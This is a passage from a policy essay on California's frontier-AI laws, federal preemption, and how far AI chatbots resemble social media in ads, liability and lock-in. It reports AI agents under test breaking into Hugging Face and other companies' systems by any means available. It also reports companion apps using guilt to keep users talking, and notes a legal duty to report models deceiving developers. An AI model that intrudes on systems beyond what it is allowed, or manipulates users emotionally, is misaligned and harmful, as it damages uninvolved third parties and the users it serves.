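After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an evidence-based policy. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It published its final report in June 2025.

The report drew on the history of older industries. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking, and energy companies hid what they knew about the effects of fossil fuels on the climate. Policymakers could have acted sooner if they had known what the companies knew. The experts said they were not accusing AI companies of similar conduct. According to the San Francisco Public Press, they cited pesticide controls, building codes and seat belt requirements as examples of rules that had protected people without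 ruining an industry.

These histories are better evidence for disclosure than for acting early. Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968, sixty years after the Model T, and still saved many lives, which is evidence against the claim that late rules fail. The tobacco case also differs from Collingridge's dilemma, because companies knew about the harms and hid them from the public, a problem that disclosure can fix. Disclosure helps less when developers lack the knowledge themselves, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work."

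Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report. At a hearing in 2025, he brought up social media again, saying that "we obviously did nothing for many years." Olle told legislators that they "blinked" when social media was new and companies told them to wait and see, and that people were now trying to "put the glitter back in the bag."

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the terms:

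- Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.
- With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
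- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- They may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million.

The law sets no safety standard of its own and creates no new liability for harm an AI system causes, as *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, pointed out. A developer with a weak framework can comply by publishing it. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* reported that Wiener answered the charge that companies would grade their own homework by saying the public and experts would do the grading.

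This is a reasonable response to the dilemma, because legislators can learn first and choose stricter rules later. In the invented example, suppose a disclosure law costs 1 and prevents no harm itself, but raises the chance of passing a later rule from 50% to 80%. The disclosure law is then worth 40*p* − 1. It is better than waiting if *p* is above about 7%, but a well-designed full rule is better still if *p* is above 15%. Disclosure therefore suits lawmakers who think serious harm is possible but not very likely, or who doubt they could design the full rule well.

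SB 53 also requires regular review, which Section 230 and COPPA lacked. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, and the emergency services office must send legislators anonymized information on incidents.

But amendments made the law less useful for early warning. Legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer need not report the theft itself unless it leads to death or injury. Civil aviation became very safe partly because the industry carefully tracks failures even when nobody dies. California does require developers to report when a model deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt, but the law leaves out many other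 near misses.

The legislature also removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers made these changes to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

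### What early rules cost

Critics of early regulation say it slows innovation and helps China, whose developers would not face the same rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned that SB 1047's vague enforcement "risks jeopardizing America's global AI leadership outright." There is some evidence that legal risk can discourage invention. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo (2022), which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

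Legislators should take such a large effect seriously, but it concerns liability, which was central to SB 1047 and which SB 53 does not change. A count of patents also doesn't measure how many injuries the threat of lawsuits prevented. In the invented example, tripling the cost of a rule raises the threshold for acting from about 13% to 35%, so a heavy cost weakens the case for early action but does not defeat it.

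When critics predicted that companies would leave, Wiener replied that people had said the same before, for instance when California passed its privacy law, and the state had remained the center of the industry. He also pointed out that SB 1047 would have applied to anyone who did business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its office to Texas. This second reply addresses the worry about other states better than the one about China, because the bill would not have covered a Chinese laboratory that ignored the Californian market. How much of a disadvantage companies would face depends on what the rules require. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a company with revenue of $500 million, but a long wait for a license could be a serious one.

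In Gans's model, a rule that delays the use of AI has a different drawback. If people discover many of AI's harms only by using it, the rule also delays that discovery. Disclosure rules avoid most of this problem because companies can still release their models and then report what goes wrong.

### The fight over preemption

Since 2025 campaigners have used the social media argument mostly to defend state laws against preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode (formerly Encode Justice) concluded that the public did not regard "waiting for Congress to act" as a coherent strategy. The vote shows very broad opposition to the moratorium, but it is weaker evidence of support for laws like SB 53, because the moratorium was broad enough to threaten state rules on deepfake pornography too.

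In February 2026, Wiener said that Congress had failed to pass a privacy law or protect minors on social media, and that it was "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI while forbidding states to act. The comparison with social media is strongest against a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, because that would repeat Congress's inaction and also block the state legislatures that tried to make up for it.

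Preemption is easier to defend when it comes with a real federal standard, because companies have a fair complaint about complying with many different state laws. SB 53 itself bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. The danger is that a weak national standard would last. Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, which is one reason states could do so little when Congress failed to revise it.

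The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force that would challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one based on notices, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits influenced that decision,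 because the state had already postponed the act once.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's proposal began as a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A time limit would at least force Congress to revisit the issue. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 mainly covers transparency and incident reporting. The bill would leave in place state protections for minors and state rules for businesses that use AI.

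On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and SB 53 remained in force. Democrats take control of the House in January. If they adopt her proposal, someone will still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

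## Whether AI resembles social media

Campaigners who cite Congress's record on social media to defend state AI laws assume that the two technologies are alike in the ways that matter. Sam Altman disagreed at the May 2023 hearing, when Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked him about false information on where to vote. He replied that he understood why people made the comparison, but "this is not social media. This is different," according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

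Sam Altman said ChatGPT was a "single player experience," in which one person drafts something, checks or changes it, and perhaps posts it elsewhere. He also said that OpenAI had no advertising business and was not trying to get people to use its product more. "We'd love it if they use it less," he told Senator Josh Hawley, because the company was short of the chips that run its models. He was more careful when Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry ads, answering "I wouldn't say never," though he preferred subscriptions.

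### OpenAI's turn to advertising

Altman's description of the business no longer holds, though he was largely right about the product. In November 2025 he was still criticizing Google's search ads as "dependent on Google doing badly," according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Two months later OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would show ads to American adults using ChatGPT for free or on Go, an $8-a-month plan. It began testing them in February, Axios reported in *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

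OpenAI's ad business grew fast. By the end of August ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to over 100,000 within months, in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December the company's finance chief put the annual rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays, but that figure followed a Cyber Monday spike and may not last, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Meta takes in $3 billion in less than a week. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, thought OpenAI was "hoping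 for a sequel" to the early growth of Google and Facebook, but he did not think it was repeating that growth.

Ads reverse the incentive that Altman described. In 2023 OpenAI paid for the computing power behind each extra conversation with a free user and earned nothing from it, while today that conversation can carry an ad. OpenAI has promised not to act on this incentive, saying "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that during the test it would keep ads away from accounts it believed belonged to minors. The format is also somewhat reassuring, because an ad below an answer about recipes earns money from someone who is about to shop, as a search ad does, whereas Facebook's feed earns more the longer people scroll. But OpenAI changed its mind about advertising, and it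 could change its mind about these promises too. Free users who refuse ads already get fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

In another sign that OpenAI now wants more use, the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set his staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The target concerns how many people come back rather than how long they stay, but it is still very different from wanting people to use ChatGPT less.

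Evidence on emotional reliance is still limited. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would have been around 1.2 million people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 paper from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported a four-week experiment with 981 adults in which the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Studies of teenagers and social media have had the same problem for years.

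### The business model

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier foresaw ads in AI. They named five features of social media that had harmed society and that they thought AI shared: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They wrote that each can do good or harm depending on who uses it.

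Their main worry about advertising was that it could be disguised. People have learned to scroll past the ads in search results, but they cannot easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. OpenAI's labels address this worry as long as OpenAI keeps ads out of the answers themselves.

Surveillance may be worse with chatbots. Social media companies have to infer what people want, and Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports analysis in which more than 2,200 companies tracked each user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. A chatbot company needs much less tracking. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, explains in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that a platform guesses someone may need a vet because they look at dog pictures, while people tell a chatbot their medical problems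 and secrets outright.

The comparison is weak on virality, because a chatbot's false answer reaches only the person who asked, while a false post can reach millions of people in minutes. AI does make it cheaper to fill social media with lies, and in 2023 researchers at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be run with ChatGPT. But here AI is worsening an existing problem with social media, and regulating the platforms might do more good than regulating the chatbot.

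### Entrenchment

Lock-in and monopolization affect whether waiting makes later rules harder to pass. AI chatbots lack much of what keeps people on social media. A student who quits TikTok loses touch with what friends are watching, but leaving ChatGPT for a rival doesn't cut anyone off from friends, and a user can try the rival first with the same question. Business customers have switched in large numbers. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, which gained the most from the shift.

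Sanders and Schneier expected a different kind of lock-in, from assistants that know the details of a person's life and chatbots that people treat as friends or therapists. The details are fairly easy to move, since a user can ask a chatbot to write out what it remembers and paste the result into a competitor. Attachment is much harder to transfer. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Those users were attached to the product even though they had no friends on it to keep them there.

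The AI industry became wealthy much sooner than the social media industry did. Investors valued OpenAI at about $90 billion within a year of ChatGPT's launch, a figure Facebook took about eight years to reach. The AI industry also put money into politics sooner. Facebook was still spending little on federal lobbying six years after its founding. Less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favored strict AI rules.

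That money seems to have achieved little in the 2026 midterms. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety rules did well. The industry was also divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This was only one election, and AI did not appear to decide many races, so the companies may just have backed losing candidates in a year when Democrats won by wide margins. Still, their losses count against the claim that AI companies have already bought their way out of regulation.

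### Liability

When Lindsey Graham brought up the bullied child whose family could not sue, Gary Marcus pointed to "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content." The distinction comes almost directly from the text of Section 230, which protects companies only for information that someone else provided. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company whose model writes a sentence seems at least partly responsible for that sentence.

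Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) reports that legal experts largely agree chatbots will not get it. Some cases are harder, such as when a chatbot quotes a defamatory web page word for word. In Los Angeles, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument about sentences its own model wrote.

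AI companies have turned to other defenses. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, invoked the First Amendment when the family of a 14-year-old sued it after he grew attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury or an appeals court. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a separate case on ordinary defamation grounds, partly because the user had been warned that ChatGPT could be wrong.

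More suits have followed. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, part of what Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* called "mounting litigation." In Florida, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has told the court that free speech cannot shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI may well win on some of these questions, which Graham's family never got to argue.

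AI differs from social media on liability, and this makes new legislation less urgent because people injured by AI can already get into court. The difference is also shrinking. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objected on Techdirt that the law's main benefit had been getting weak cases dismissed early. To avoid repeating Section 230, Congress would first have to avoid giving AI developers similar protection.

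### What carries over from a loose analogy

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024), which the machine learning conference ICML accepted as a position paper in 2025, makes the most systematic comparison. Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, compared 21 features of the two technologies and found that they share 12. Both, for example, record what users do, personalize what they see, moderate content and hide how their algorithms reach decisions. The other nine features differ. For instance, social media connects users to one another and provides an endless supply of content, while a chatbot holds a dialogue, usually gives one answer at a time and serves many purposes.

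Counting shared features is a weak test of whether AI resembles social media. A search engine also has most of the 12 shared features, and two of the three that only social media has, connections between users and endless content, are major sources of complaints about it. Appel calls the analogy imperfect. She mentions that chatbots are harder to audit because their output is probabilistic, that liability is unsettled, and that some people think AI could be far more destructive. She also noted in 2024 that AI companies leaned toward subscriptions while social media relied on ads, a contrast that OpenAI has since weakened.

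She nevertheless concludes that most of the differences are "differences in degree, and not differences in kind" for regulators. This is more convincing once her purpose is clear. Her paper is about content moderation, and she recommends reusing methods that people developed for social media:

- countering political bias and the perception of it, through transparency, researchers' access to data and input from the public;
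- hiring staff to work on specific problems such as young people's well-being and elections;
- funding social science on how people and these systems affect each other;
- paying more attention to users outside the United States.

A regulator can borrow an audit procedure from social media even if chatbots do quite different harm. Borrowing it does not require acting before the harms are evident, although having the methods ready would save time.

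Belli draws three lessons, about outside audits, privacy and incentives. He starts with audits because social media companies gave researchers access voluntarily and then withdrew it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring its platforms, in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Belli complains that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. He would prefer something like European food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities take samples.

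His lesson on privacy is that even where strong laws passed, they came after companies had built their businesses on personal data. The analogy gives its best reason to hurry here, because ChatGPT's advertising business is less than a year old and small by the standards of Google or Meta. A law on what advertisers may learn from conversations would therefore upset fewer established interests now than in five years. His last lesson is about incentives, drawn from the "rabbit holes" that people blamed on recommendation systems designed to maximize engagement. Whether chatbots will have the same fault depends on how much companies come to rely on attention for income.

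### Slow harm and sudden harm

Most of the harm that people attribute to social media builds up slowly, across millions of users, and researchers still argue about its size. SB 53 instead deals with catastrophes that happen in a single incident, and the victims may never have used AI.

A mild example came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three companies. Masnick, writing on Techdirt, thought it misleading to call the agents rogue, since they were using any means available to pursue the goals people had given them. Nobody died, but the companies they broke into had not agreed to be involved, and the agents worked much faster than human hackers.

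Altman told Klobuchar that because AI is different, "the response that we need is different." Critics of early regulation can go further and argue that a weak resemblance cannot justify a policy, since AI partly resembles many things. Congress also mostly left search engines alone, and few people regard them as a disaster, so someone could use that equally good comparison to argue that lawmakers should wait. If campaigners choose the social media comparison because they already favor regulation, it adds nothing to their case.

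Antonina Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, accepts the difference but draws the opposite conclusion. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), she calls the potential harm "qualitatively different" because advanced AI systems make decisions and take actions as well as spread content, and could help with cyberattacks or weapons. She thinks this leaves less time to correct mistakes. A rule passed after a catastrophe can only prevent another one, whereas late rules on social media still protect the children who join the following year.

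In the invented example, if lawmakers could easily catch up later, the chance of harm must be above 50% to justify acting now. If a late rule would prevent nothing, a 10% chance is enough, and if the harm is also ten times as large, 1% is enough. These figures assume that the early rule works, which is a strong assumption when nobody has seen the danger yet.

Vykhrest's reply is good, but it changes the argument, which now depends on lawmakers being the same rather than on AI resembling social media. If they were late for a harm that took fifteen years to develop, they are likely to be late for one that takes a week. Even that is open to doubt, because legislatures often move faster after a sudden disaster than after a slow one. Congress tightened the rules for testing drugs in October 1962, less than a year after doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects. A serious but limited AI accident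 might lead to a law more quickly than teenagers' unhappiness did over two decades. But the law would not help the people harmed in that accident, and the first accident may not be limited.

### Companion chatbots and frontier models

The comparison works much better for some AI products than for others:

| | Social media feeds | Companion chatbots | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
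| Who gets hurt | Mostly users, many of them young | Mostly users, many of them young | Anyone, including people who never used AI |
| How | Long use of a product that holds attention | Long use of a product people grow attached to | A single misuse or loss of control |
| How people find out | Surveys, leaks and lawsuits | Surveys, chat logs and lawsuits | Tests, near misses or the disaster itself |
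| What a late rule can do | Protect later users | Protect later users | Prevent a second disaster |

Companion chatbots resemble social media in their reach among teenagers and their tactics for keeping users engaged. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In their experiments, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Many such apps rely on subscriptions, which give companies a reason to keep people talking even without advertisers.

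Users get around age limits on AI chatbots, as they do on social media. Altman told Jon Ossoff in 2023 that ChatGPT's users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, and that people got around this "all the time." Ossoff advised him to get "way ahead of this issue," because companies that depend on screen time had designed their products to maximize it, including for children. Two years later, a leaked policy showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors.

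But companies and lawmakers can correct these harms after they appear. In November 2025, after the lawsuits, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, two weeks after SB 53. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide, to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and to keep sexually explicit material from them. It also lets injured users sue. Nearly every clause addresses a complaint that parents had already made about social media. The experts behind SB 53 had instead drawn mainly on the examples of tobacco and energy companies.
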